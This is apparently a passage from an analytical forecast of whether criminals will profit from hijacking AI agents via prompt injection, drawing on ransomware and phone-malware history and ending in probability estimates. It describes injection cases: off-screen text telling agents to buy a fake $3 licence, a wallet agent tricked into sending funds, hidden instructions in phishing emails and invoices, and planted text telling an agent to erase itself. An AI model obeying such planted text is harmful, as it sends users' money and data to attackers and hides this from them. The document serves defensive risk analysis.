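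Theft alone takes the gang less work because it doesn't have to install ransomware across a whole network. But a promise to delete stolen data is worth much less to the victim than a decryption key, because the victim can test a key but can't check that every copy of the data is gone. Leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group, which mostly steals data without locking it, identified several victims who had paid to keep their break-ins secret. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid after attacks that involved theft alone, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler tactics with a more predictable income (*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026).

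### Why payments can fall while attacks rise

Chainalysis adds up payments to addresses it has linked to ransomware gangs. It keeps finding more of these addresses, so its totals for past years usually grow.

| Year | First estimate | Latest estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $602 million | $1,086 million | 80% |
| 2022 | $457 million | $637 million | 39% |
| 2023 | $1,100 million | $1,230 million | 12% |
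| 2024 | $814 million | $892 million | 10% |
| 2025 | $820 million | Not yet revised | |

ETHNews' *Ransomware Payments Drop to $820M in 2025 Despite Record Attacks* (2026) gives the latest estimates, including $997 million for 2020. The Record's *Ransomware revenue fell by $300 million in 2022 as more victims refuse* gives the first estimates for 2021 and 2022, ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* gives the first for 2023, and a TechTarget article gives the first for 2024.

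Comparing a year's first total with the previous year's revised one exaggerates the fall in ransom payments. The first estimate for 2025 is 8% below the revised figure for 2024, but almost 1% above the first estimate for 2024. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, which would erase the decline. The evidence for a fall in 2024 is stronger. The latest estimates show a 27% drop, and FinCEN's figures, which come from reports by US financial institutions, show a drop from about $1.1 billion to $734 million. FinCEN points to police operations against two leading gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit.

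The gangs' total income is the number of attacks times the share of victims who pay times the average payment. In 2025, the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50% while total payments fell by 8%, so each claimed attack brought in about 39% less. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the share of ransoms paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8% that year. If that is right, the average payment must have risen by about 36%.

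The drop in the share is suspiciously steep, because it fell by less than ten percentage points in each of the previous two years. Gangs have reason to exaggerate their number of victims, and the security company Arete told Chainalysis that some had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. Payments that Chainalysis hasn't yet found would also make the share look too low. Still, Coveware sees the same trend among its own clients, and better backups, more pressure from regulators, and less trust in criminals' promises could plausibly explain it.

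Gangs can keep attacking even as each attack earns less, because attacks also cost less. New gangs also keep joining. Check Point counted 93 active groups in the second quarter of 2026, up from 71 in the first. It also found 33% more claimed victims than a year earlier. Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports figures from the security company Bitdefender that show a rise of only 6% for the whole first half. An unusually busy first quarter in 2025 could explain the gap.

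### How a hijacked agent could earn money

Like ransomware before 2013, prompt injection may now be a technique that works but gives attackers no good way to get paid. How much an attacker could earn from a hijacked agent depends on what the agent can access.

An attacker who used an email like EchoLeak's to copy a company's confidential files would not need a new way to be paid, because they could demand a ransom in bitcoin, as gangs already do. But few companies now pay to keep stolen files private, and gangs can buy ordinary access to a company instead. If that access costs $439 on average, a gang has little reason to pay much more for a hijacked agent that reaches the same files. The hypothetical $30,000 attack from the earlier example would have to replace about 68 such purchases to cover its cost. An agent that could read an entire company's mail would be worth more, since brokers also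 charge more for accounts with greater privileges.

Scammers who fool an AI system that reviews advertisements don't need a new way to be paid either. They make money from people who see the advertisement and fall for it, as the scammers behind the fake "military glasses" page presumably intended. Their gain from the injection is the money they make from advertisements the system would otherwise have rejected.

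An attacker could pose as a seller to a shopping agent. Planted text might send the agent to a fake shop or persuade it that the user needs something extra. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released a protocol that lets agents buy from shops. The same month, Google announced another, in which the user signs a record of what the agent may buy. Such a record could stop Maria's agent from buying gift cards when she had asked for running shoes. But if the record let the agent choose the shop, the agent might still buy the shoes from one that never sends them.

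An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet gives an attacker the most direct way to get paid, because the agent can send the money itself and nobody can reverse the transfer. Freysa, the agent that lost about $47,000 in November 2024, had such a wallet and an instruction never to give the money away. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of each fee went into the prize. After 481 messages had failed, one player got the agent to treat its command for sending money as the one for receiving it. This shows that an instruction alone is weak protection for a wallet. It is very limited evidence about crime, because this was a game and the players had funded most of the prize. A criminal would have to find an agent with that much money and no other protection, and few people would knowingly run one.

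### The three-dollar licence

The fraudulent pages that Zscaler described in July 2026 are better evidence of criminal intent. One posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software, and the scammers had filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches. They also placed text off the screen, where only software would read it, to tell agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. An agent could pay by card or send about the same amount in the cryptocurrency ether, and would receive a fake key. Zscaler linked the page to ten code projects that led to similar sites.

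Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in an environment with no real money. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini paid. All four were old models by December 2026. An agent with a spending limit might well have paid too, since $3 is a small sum. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*) that the scammers may have chosen small amounts to stay under such limits and avoid fraud alerts.

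Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. The scammers' wallet had received money, but only in amounts larger than the one demanded on the page, perhaps from earlier scams. The scam could have earned money through card payments, which wouldn't appear in the wallet. But some of that money might have come from people, because human visitors saw the same demand.

The payments are also small compared with ransoms. The scammers would need 334 payments a month to earn $1,000. If the agents that found the page were split evenly among Zscaler's 26 models, that would take about 2,200 visits by agents able to pay without asking. Matching the 2025 median ransom, which Chainalysis puts at $59,556, would take almost 20,000 payments.

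### Reversals, limits and fraud checks

Unlike a ransomware victim, who knowingly decides to pay, the owner of a hijacked agent hasn't agreed to the payment and will probably object on seeing the charge. If the agent paid by card, the owner can ask the bank for the money back, and the payment company can close the seller's account. But many people won't notice a $3 charge, and a bank might argue that a customer who gave an agent a card had authorised its purchases.

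Spending limits prevent payments as large as a ransom, so they push attackers towards taking small payments from many agents. That makes fraud checks more useful, because thousands of identical payments to one new seller are easy to spot. Attackers can spread the payments over many accounts, but opening and replacing those accounts costs money.

Banker recommends that a person approve every payment. This would help most with purchases unrelated to the user's task. It would help less with the fake licence, because a developer who wanted the error fixed might find $3 reasonable, and the page was designed to fool developers.

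These defences protect cards well but cryptocurrency poorly, so how agents pay may matter more to mass attackers than how many agents there are. If most agents use cards with low limits, hijacking them for payments will probably remain a minor kind of fraud. If many people give agents well-funded wallets and let them pay without approval, attackers will have something close to what bitcoin gave ransomware gangs. Even then, a hijacked agent can take only what is in the wallet, whereas a ransomware gang can demand as much as the company might pay.

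### Signs that hijacking agents has become a business

The clearest sign would be payments reaching attackers. On a public cryptocurrency ledger, researchers who find a malicious page can check whether its wallet has received many payments of exactly the amount the page requests. Zscaler checked and found none. For card payments, banks and payment companies would have to report losses from hijacked agents separately from other fraud.

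Changes in how criminals sell their tools would also be informative. The sellers that Proofpoint found charge a subscription, which earns them money even if the toolkit never works. If sellers instead took a share of the proceeds, as ransomware developers do, that would suggest they expect the attacks to make money. Brokers might also begin to sell access to hijacked agents at a going rate. Those sales could give early warning of attacks, since Chainalysis found that days of unusually high payments to access brokers tend to come about a month before a rise in ransomware payments.

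If scammers kept rewriting their planted text whenever it stopped working on a new model, that would be another sign that the attacks make money, since only income could justify the effort. A rise in the number of pages with planted instructions would be much weaker evidence, because such pages cost almost nothing to make. Criminals' own claims deserve as little trust here as the victim lists on ransomware sites.

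## Mobile phones: forecasts of mass malware and what followed

In all five earlier cases, criminals eventually adopted the attack. Someone forecasting from those cases alone would expect criminals to adopt any attack that researchers demonstrate. Phones are a useful check on that expectation. Experts began predicting mass phone malware in 2004, but studies of US networks from 2012 to early 2015 found very little. Criminals did make money from phones later, but mostly in ways the first forecasts had not described.

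### Cabir and the forecasts

In June 2004 a group of virus writers called 29A created Cabir, the first smartphone worm, according to the security company Kaspersky. It ran on Symbian, then the leading smartphone system, and spread over Bluetooth to phones within about ten metres. The recipient had to accept the file, and the worm did little harm beyond draining the battery. Slides from a 2007 USENIX talk list sightings in more than 20 places.

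In late 2004, InformationWeek's *Dial V For Virus* quoted John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner, who expected a worm like Slammer to hit phones around 2006. About six months later, he and a colleague ruled out a fast-spreading worm before the end of 2007, according to The Register's *World is safe from mobile viruses for a few more years* (2005). They said smartphones would first have to reach 30% of the market, and 30% of users would have to receive email attachments regularly. TechSpot reported that these conditions should exist by around the end of 2007, which made Gartner's earliest possible date sound more like a prediction.

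In *Malware Goes Mobile*, Hypponen (2006) compared phones with PCs in 1988, just before PC viruses took off. He warned that phone malware could become a bigger problem than PC malware unless phone makers, networks and security companies acted together. In 2008, eWeek's *The Security Threat in Your Pocket* quoted a similar forecast, based partly on the use of phones for payments. Cisco (2010), in a report released in January 2011, named Android and Apple's systems as likely main targets for that year, arguing that criminals would move to phones because Windows had become harder to attack.

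Pescatore's first forecast was wrong, and his second was correct but limited. Hypponen's forecast is hard to judge because it depended on what the industry did, and some phone networks were already filtering out infected messages. Hypponen worked for F-Secure, which sold antivirus software for phones. His evidence included a rise from one kind of phone malware to more than 300 in just over two years, but that doesn't show how many phones were infected.

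Past adoption lags would also have misled a forecaster. Counted from Cabir, the lag of about nine years for SQL injection would have put mass attacks on phones in mid-2013, and the lag for network worms would have put them in early 2017. By December 2026, more than 22 years after Cabir, no phone worm had caused an outbreak like Slammer.

### Measurements on US networks

Three studies measured infections directly: *The Core of the Matter* (Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013), *Uncovering the Footprints of Malicious Traffic in Cellular Data Networks* (Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah, 2015), and Verizon's yearly report on data breaches (2015).

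| Study | Period | What counted as an infection | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever and colleagues | 21 days, April to June 2012 | The phone looked up a domain name used by known phone malware | 0.0009% |
| Raghuramu and colleagues | One week, summer 2013 | The phone set off a security alert, including alerts for adware and leaks of its location | 0.17% |
| Verizon | July 2014 to January 2015 | The phone had malware more serious than adware | 0.03% a week |

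The first figure comes from 3,492 infected devices out of about 380 million, more phones than any US network had. The total is that high because the researchers couldn't recognise a phone from one day to the next, so a phone that appeared on all 21 days counted 21 times. The network had about 18 million identifiable phones a day. The 3,492 infected devices could be that many different phones, each seen once, or about 166 phones seen every day, so the true share was between 0.0009% and about 0.02%.

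The infection rate could be a little higher, because the researchers left out devices that they couldn't confidently identify as phones. Including those devices raises the count to 9,033 and the upper limit to about 0.04%. Many of them were probably phones, since all the malware was for Android. *Characterizing Malicious Traffic on Cellular Networks* (Lever, 2017) reports a repeat of the measurement in November 2014, which found 9,688 infected devices on a network with about 151 million devices a day, or 0.0064%.

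This method misses malware that uses domains nobody has listed yet. One campaign that Lever and colleagues followed had ended months before anyone publicly identified its malware. The method also misses phones on Wi-Fi, and malware that earns money by sending expensive text messages without using the internet.

Raghuramu and colleagues looked for more kinds of suspicious traffic and found a rate almost 190 times the published 0.0009%. Most of that gap comes from how Lever and colleagues counted phones. The new rate is only about nine times the 0.02% limit, and it includes adware and apps that leaked a phone's location or identity number. Trojans, malware disguised as useful software, affected 1,669 of more than two million phones, or about 0.08%.

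Verizon's figure has a different problem, which is that the percentage doesn't match the number of phones. A co-author told iTnews (*Mobile security threat 'overstated'*) that 0.03% was about 100 phones a week, and the chart in Verizon's report stops at 150. But Verizon was monitoring tens of millions of phones, and 0.03% of just ten million is 3,000. If the count of 100 is right, the percentage is at least 30 times too high.

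Verizon also found that phones were rarely involved in the company data breaches it investigated. Such investigations would miss most thefts from private individuals. Fortune (2015) contrasts Verizon's report with a more pessimistic one from Lookout, which sells phone security. In Lookout's survey, 82% of respondents said employees could reach most of their company's data from mobile devices. That shows what a successful attacker could have stolen, but not how often such thefts happened.

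Despite these flaws, all the studies found serious malware on fewer than one phone in a thousand. None covered countries where people relied more on unofficial app stores, so the rates there may have been much higher.

### Why the expected attacks stalled

Review by app stores can't be the whole explanation. Of the ten malware families Lever and colleagues found, four had got into Google Play, the official Android store, and those four made up 71% of the infections. Far more Americans used Google Play than other stores, so this doesn't mean it was riskier. Google could also remove a malicious app from phones remotely after discovering it. The researchers credit this with keeping the numbers low, but the most common family was still active six months after its discovery. The second most common, NotCompatible, spread through hacked websites rather than app stores.

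A comparison of app stores gives some evidence that the official ones were safer. About 10% of the domains in Google Play apps led to servers linked to more than one piece of malware, compared with about 23% of the servers contacted by apps from SoftAndroid, a Russian store. However, the Google Play sample contained only the most popular free apps, which probably look cleaner than average in any store. Harmless apps can also share a server with malware.

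The iPhone had stricter controls than Android, and all ten families ran only on Android. Verizon found that most suspicious activity on iPhones was failed attacks meant for Android. Both systems isolate apps from each other, so isolation can't explain the difference. Apple allowed apps only from its own store, unless owners removed the restriction, and it sent updates straight to phones. Android allowed other stores, and its updates usually had to go through phone makers. The comparison supports central control in general, but it can't separate the effect of app review from that of updates.

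The iPhone's advantage was smaller for threats that don't arrive as apps. An app store can reject malicious apps, but it doesn't check the websites people visit. Lever and colleagues found that 8.8% of iPhones contacted suspicious servers, compared with 8.2% of other phones. Raghuramu and colleagues, who also looked beyond malicious apps, found threats on 0.22% of iPhones and 0.39% of Android phones.

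Isolation also doesn't explain the early years. Early Symbian phones had little isolation, and CommWarrior, a worm that appeared in 2005, could insert itself into the installation files of other programs. Symbian ran on about 70% of smartphones in 2006, which gave attackers a large, uniform target. CommWarrior could spread by picture message as well as Bluetooth, and it repeated its permission prompts until the owner accepted, but it didn't cause an outbreak like Slammer's.

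Attackers probably lacked a good reason to try harder. In Dark Reading's *Verizon DBIR*, Verizon's Marc Spitler said that criminals made money from hijacked computers by sending spam or knocking websites offline, and wouldn't do this with phones. Hypponen had pointed out in 2006 that phones did have one advantage for thieves, a built-in way to charge the owner. A malicious program called RedBrowser sent text messages to a Russian number at about $5 each. But the thief got the money only if the phone company made the customer pay, and researchers had seen the program only in Russia.

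PCs also remained easier to attack for longer than Cisco expected. Windows was becoming more secure, as Cisco had said, but many criminals went back to Office macros in the early 2010s instead of moving to phones. Macros let them attack the same office computers with only a new kind of email attachment, while phones would have required new malware, a new way to deliver it and often a new way to get paid.

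The best explanation is probably that attacks on phones earned too little for most criminals to invest in them, while central control limited the damage from those who did. Attacks on bank customers later grew even though phones kept their app review and isolation, which fits this explanation.

### Banking malware and spyware in 2025 and 2026

Kaspersky's *Mobile malware evolution in 2025* reports 255,090 new installation files that year for banking Trojans, programs that steal from people who bank on their phones. That was several times as many as in earlier years. It also reports that attacks with these Trojans rose by 56%. TechNadu's *Q1 2026 Android Threat Landscape* reports another 162,275 files in the first quarter of 2026.

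The number of files exaggerates the growth, because criminals can produce many versions of one program to get past antivirus software. The company's figures on attacks are more useful, but they cover only its own customers. Total attacks on those customers' phones, including adware, fell from about 1.17 million a month in 2025 to about 0.89 million in early 2026. Criminals seem to be concentrating on malware that pays better. Several banking Trojans each attack mostly one country, such as Türkiye or India, so studies of US networks could easily miss them.

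Some attackers now infect phones during manufacture. Keenadu, for example, is malware added to a phone's built-in software. It loads a copy of itself into every app, so neither app review nor app isolation helps. Shafirko (2026), in *Kaspersky заявил о росте числа Android-устройств c троянами*, reports that Kaspersky had found it on more than 220,000 devices. Monthly detections of preinstalled malware more than doubled between November 2025 and October 2026.

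In March 2026, almost 19 years after the first iPhone went on sale, Google and the phone security company iVerify described Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for older versions of the iPhone's software. SecurityWeek reports that Russian state hackers had used it against Ukrainians. According to The Hacker News (2026), iVerify called the use of Coruna the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones and said that such tools were passing from spyware companies to governments and then to criminals.

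A second kit, DarkSword, spread faster. *DarkSword Malware* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a version leaked onto the internet a week after researchers identified the kit, and that others were using it more broadly. Apple had released patches, but these protected only the people who installed them. SecurityWeek reports that iVerify estimated 14.2% of iPhone users, with about 221 million devices, still had vulnerable versions of iOS.

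The forecast of a phone version of Slammer was wrong. The broader forecast that criminals would find phones profitable was early. Hypponen was right that criminals would use phones to steal money, but he expected trouble within a few years, which was too early by ten years or more. Cisco was right about which systems criminals would attack, but 2011 was too soon for mass attacks in the United States. None of these figures shows that phone malware has become a bigger problem than PC malware.

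### Agents with and without a controlled platform

An agent hosted by a provider has some of an iPhone's protections, such as isolation and central updates. The updates work better than on phones because users can't leave an old version running. A leaked attack like DarkSword might work against a hosted agent for only hours or days after the provider learned of it.

Agents that people run on their own machines, such as OpenClaw, are more like PCs or early Symbian phones. If attacks on agents follow the same pattern as attacks on phones, they should become common on these machines first.

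But the comparison with phones is too reassuring in one respect. Isolation works on phones because a game doesn't need to read the owner's bank messages. Maria's agent is useful because it can combine her mail, her calendar and her team's files, so even a well-isolated agent must be able to cross the kind of boundaries between apps that protect her phone.

App review has a similar limit, because nobody reviews the emails and web pages that carry planted text. NotCompatible and the websites that delivered DarkSword also reached phones outside the app stores. Such attacks were exceptions on phones, but agents routinely read unchecked text. A provider's control over its platform should therefore do more to stop malicious add-ons and worms than to stop prompt injection.

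Phones became much more attractive to thieves once people used them for banking. Being able to make payments could make agents much more attractive too, and the change could come faster. Phone owners took years to start banking on their phones, but a provider can add payments to millions of existing agents with one update.

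## What the cases have in common and what they predict for agents

In five of the six cases, a new interface gave attackers a new way in, but criminals usually waited until the attack was also profitable. Where the table gives two lags, the second uses a different defensible start or end date.

| Case | New interface | Economic change | Defenders' move | Adoption lag | Response lag | Where attackers went |
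|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Websites passed strangers' text to databases | Probably more sites with data worth stealing | Parameterised queries, then better defaults | About 9 years | About 12 years, or 2 to 3 | To any site with an unsafe form |
| Network worms | Uniform computers that stayed online | Quiet hijacking began to pay | Firewall on by default in 2004 | 12 years 8 months | 3 years | From loud outbreaks to hidden control |
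| Office macros | Documents that ran programs | Macros began to install profitable malware | Default block in 2022 | 3 years 8 months, or near zero | 23 years, or about 10 | To disk images, shortcuts and OneNote |
| Software packages | Registries with automatic installation | One stolen token opened many more accounts | Signing, scanning and optional delays | 2 years 3 months, or 9 years 3 months | Not over after nearly 8 years | To add-ons for agents |
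| Ransomware | None | Bitcoin | Backups, which each victim must set up | Almost 24 years, or under 5 from bitcoin's launch | Over 13 years so far | From families to companies, and from locking files to stealing them |
| Phones | Smartphones with Bluetooth, messages and apps | Banking by phone | App review, isolation and central updates | No large worm in 22 years | Defences came first | From worms to banking Trojans |

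The lag for macro viruses runs from Concept in the summer of 1995 to Melissa in March 1999. A difference of a month or two matters when the lags are used in a forecast.

### Causes that recur

Ransomware is the only case without a new interface, because gangs reached victims in ways criminals had used for years. But a new interface isn't enough on its own. Smartphones gave attackers several new routes from 2004, but no phone worm spread the way Slammer did.

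Money explains the timing better. Ransomware grew large after bitcoin arrived, macro attacks came back when criminals found a profitable use for them, and phones became worth attacking once people used them for banking. The Code Red and Slammer worms don't fit this pattern, because neither earned its author anything. Still, large worms became rare just as criminals found quieter uses for hijacked computers.

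Only the macro case clearly shows displacement, and that shift was much faster than the others. Attackers switched within about a year because they had an income to protect and researchers had already published substitutes for macros. Malicious add-ons for agents also appeared quickly, within months, because criminals already knew the techniques.

Six cases can't prove that any of these causes matters. A factor that had nothing to do with attacks but was present in half of all technologies would still appear in at least five of six cases about 11% of the time (7 in 64). If all three causes were irrelevant in this way, there would be about a 29% chance of at least one appearing that often. New interfaces are probably present in more than half of technologies, since nearly every successful technology has one, so they would be even more likely to appear that often by chance.

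The labels are also loose, because anyone who knows that an attack became common can usually find something that had recently become cheaper or more profitable. The cases aren't independent either. Some groups that spread malware by email sold access to infected computers, and ransomware gangs buy such access. A fair test would list new technologies before anyone knew which ones criminals would exploit, then check the list against what happened. The six cases can give a rough starting probability, but not much more.

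### How quickly agents are changing

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the "time horizon" of models working unaided. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold rise in a year.

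An agent with a longer time horizon reads more text from strangers as it works, and if it is hijacked, it can do more damage before anyone checks. But the horizon measures only ability, and autonomy also depends on permission. Maria's agent might be capable of 27 hours of work and still have to ask before sending each email.

The number of agents also matters, because it determines how many victims one planted text can reach. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch expects growth to slow. Two more years at the faster rate would multiply capacity by 21, and two years at the slower rate would multiply it by almost 7.

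*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that hardware made over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The estimate is based on how many chips could be made with projected shipments of fast memory, which limits chip production. Actual numbers could be lower, because data centres may open late and people may not have work for that many agents. The cheaper models are the bigger security worry, because smaller models have generally resisted prompt injections less well.

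Nobody seems to have published the figure a forecaster would most want, which is the share of agents that can reach mail, code or money. The nearest substitute is Stein's count of downloaded tools, most of which can now make changes, but it doesn't separate tools that pay bills from tools that rename files. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, says in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that companies may not know what access they have granted, because software they approved long ago has since gained AI features.

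Attacks are also getting cheaper. The November *Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from patches that hadn't yet reached users. If the criminal group in the earlier invented example had paid $1,000 for its attack instead of $30,000, it would have recovered the money in a little over a month. The comparison is loose because a browser exploit isn't a prompt injection, but attackers could use the same method against any agent whose developers publish fixes before users install them.

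Some criminals use AI models without paying for them. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums runs on stolen keys for AI services. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use.

Yet the number of victims may not have risen. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch data in which cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of the model Claude Fable 5. That is a reason not to assume that cheaper attacks quickly lead to more harm.

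### Whether mass use has already happened

In this forecast, mass malicious use means that one criminal group planted text that made agents belonging to at least 1,000 different people or organisations take a harmful action themselves, such as sending files or making a payment. A government agency, an agent's provider or two independent security companies must have documented it.

The phishing emails of October 2026 come closest. The visible part of the email was an ordinary trick aimed at people, a password-protected attachment with the password in the message. The hidden part could make an assistant's summary describe the email as urgent or legitimate. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority, so that an employee would send the money. Mascellino notes that Barracuda didn't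 state how widespread the October campaign was, but even a very large campaign of this kind wouldn't meet the definition, because an assistant that repeats a lie hasn't acted for the attacker in the required sense.

The other evidence also falls short. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers, who wrote in the spring that attackers had not "productionized this research at scale". Proofpoint had not seen the email version regularly or at large scale by July, and nobody has shown that a real agent paid for the fake licence that Zscaler found.

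Mass use had probably not happened by 5 December 2026, but it could have gone unnoticed. One calendar invitation that Proofpoint found in the criminals' toolkits contained an instruction for the agent to delete the planted text once it had finished.

### A base rate from the six cases

Researchers described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, three years and ten months ago. SQL injection, worms, ransomware and phone worms also had not arrived by that age, and none of them arrived in the next two years. Package attacks had arrived earlier, and macros had arrived just two or three months before that age.

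None out of four doesn't mean that the probability is zero. Laplace's rule of succession estimates it as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of cases and *s* is the number that arrived. The rule starts by treating every possible frequency *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the frequency is *q*, the chance that four cases in a row fail to arrive is (1 − *q*)^4. Averaging *q* with those chances as weights gives

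∫ *q*(1 − *q*)^4 d*q* / ∫ (1 − *q*)^4 d*q* = (1/30) / (1/5) = 1/6,

or about 17%, with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the same as adding one imaginary arrival and one imaginary failure to the real cases. As no real case arrived, the 17% comes entirely from the imaginary one. The same calculation puts 90% of the probability on frequencies between 1% and 45%, so four cases tell us very little.

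February 2023 may also be too early a starting date, because few assistants could do much then. Agents that acted on mail and code were common by mid-2025, about 17 months ago. None of the six attacks had arrived 17 months after its own starting date, and only package attacks arrived in the two years after that, which gives an estimate of 2/8, or 25%, for the next two years.

| Starting point and choice of dates | Cases still waiting | Arrived in the next two years | Laplace's rule |
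|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 4 | 0 | 1/6, or 17% |
| February 2023, package attacks dated to Shai-Hulud | 5 | 0 | 1/7, or 14% |
| February 2023, ransomware counted from bitcoin's launch | 4 | 1 | 2/6, or 33% |
| Mid-2025 | 6 | 1 | 2/8, or 25% |
| Mid-2025, macro attacks counted as immediate | 5 | 1 | 2/7, or 29% |
| April 2025 | 6 | 2 | 3/8, or 38% |

Moving the start from July to April 2025 raises the estimate from 25% to 38%, only because Melissa then falls inside the window. The later starts also make the comparison a little unfair, since they move the starting point for agents but not for the past cases. SQL injection would have a shorter lag too if it were counted from when websites with databases became common. About 20% is a reasonable starting figure, as is anything from 15% to 30%.

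### Adjusting for toolkits, costs and access

The simplest way to adjust the figure openly is to convert it to odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by a number above one if it makes mass use more likely, or below one if less likely. The multipliers below are judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Reason for not going further |
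|---|---|---|
| Toolkits are on sale and criminals are testing injections | 1.5 | Nobody has shown that the toolkits earn money |
| Attacks cost less to build | 1.5 | Ordinary phishing gets cheaper too |
| More agents can reach mail, code and money | 2 | Access was also growing while the past attacks waited |
| Newer models resist better, and providers can fix hosted agents at once | 0.6 | Many people run agents themselves, often on weaker models |

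The odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.675, which is a probability of 0.675 / 1.675, or about 40%.

The first two rows overlap, since a toolkit is one way of making an attack cheaper. Dropping either row lowers the estimate to 31%, while leaving out the defences raises it to 53%. A reader who thinks the new models have nearly solved the problem could reasonably use 0.2 in the last row, which gives 18%. That reader would have to explain why attacks on Gemini 4 Argon still succeeded in a third of scenarios when an equally strong model attacked it repeatedly.

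### What other forecasters expect

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that AI would mostly improve existing methods of attack instead of creating new ones. It also forecast that attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems connected to a company's data, using methods that include indirect prompt injection. The NCSC defines "almost certain" as a probability of at least 95%. The second forecast has already come true if a few attempts are enough, but it doesn't cover whether such attacks would become widespread.

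The NCSC also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed to guide them. That now looks too cautious. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against flaws in the PaperCut printing software. The agents first ran code on a victim's system within four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. According to Axios, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so one such miss doesn't show that the NCSC forecasts badly.

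*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, projects AI's "hacking horizon", the length of hacking task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a top team of five would take. Dean expected the best internal model to reach five hours, or 25 person-hours, by December 2026. That is close to METR's 27 hours, although METR tested public models, mostly on software tasks other than hacking. The forecast then rises 40,000-fold, to 200,000 hours by December 2027, because in the scenario AI greatly speeds up its own development. Dean also reports that 21 of 27 people at a security workshop expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030.

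Such a jump would make attacks on agents very cheap to develop. But the supplement doesn't forecast how often criminals will hijack other people's agents, and a better hacker might prefer to break into the company directly.

Gerry told Axios in August 2026 that hacked agents would become "the No. 1 attack vector". The prediction has no date or probability, so it can hardly turn out wrong. It also needs a clearer measure, because the theft of an agent's access token could count as either an attack on an agent or an attack on a person's identity, such as a stolen login. Identity attacks made up 60% of the incidents that Cisco responded to in 2024. Gerry's more useful claim is that the attacks will mostly hit companies, because that is where most agents are.

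### Two formal models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as AI models scored higher on two hacking tests. They took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give their estimates separately, discuss where they differ and then estimate again. Language models playing the part of experts then supplied estimates on a larger scale.

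The AI capabilities of the time increased expected harm in seven of the nine models. Expected harm is the product of four factors, so modest increases in each can produce a large increase overall. If AI raised each factor by 20%, expected harm would roughly double (1.2^4 ≈ 2.07).

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted smaller effects. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They study attacks made with AI, but the same four factors would suit attacks on agents. The starting values would be harder to set, because the researchers took theirs from past attacks and threat data, and there are hardly any confirmed victims of hijacked agents to count.

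Cosandal and colleagues instead model a race between attackers and defenders over each software flaw. Attackers who find a flaw attract others to it, and each one exploits it and leaves. Defenders have to discover the flaw and then work through a queue of flaws to patch. Let *g* be the rate at which attackers attract others minus the rate at which they leave, *d* the rate at which defenders discover a flaw, *m* the rate at which they patch, and *v* the rate at which new flaws appear. In the researchers' main model, the expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

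*g* < *d* and *g* < *m* − *v*.

While a flaw stays open, the expected number of attackers grows exponentially at rate *g*. The share of flaws still open shrinks exponentially, at the slower of the two defensive rates. If *g* is higher than that defensive rate, the few flaws that stay open unusually long are exploited so many times that the average number of exploits per flaw is infinite.

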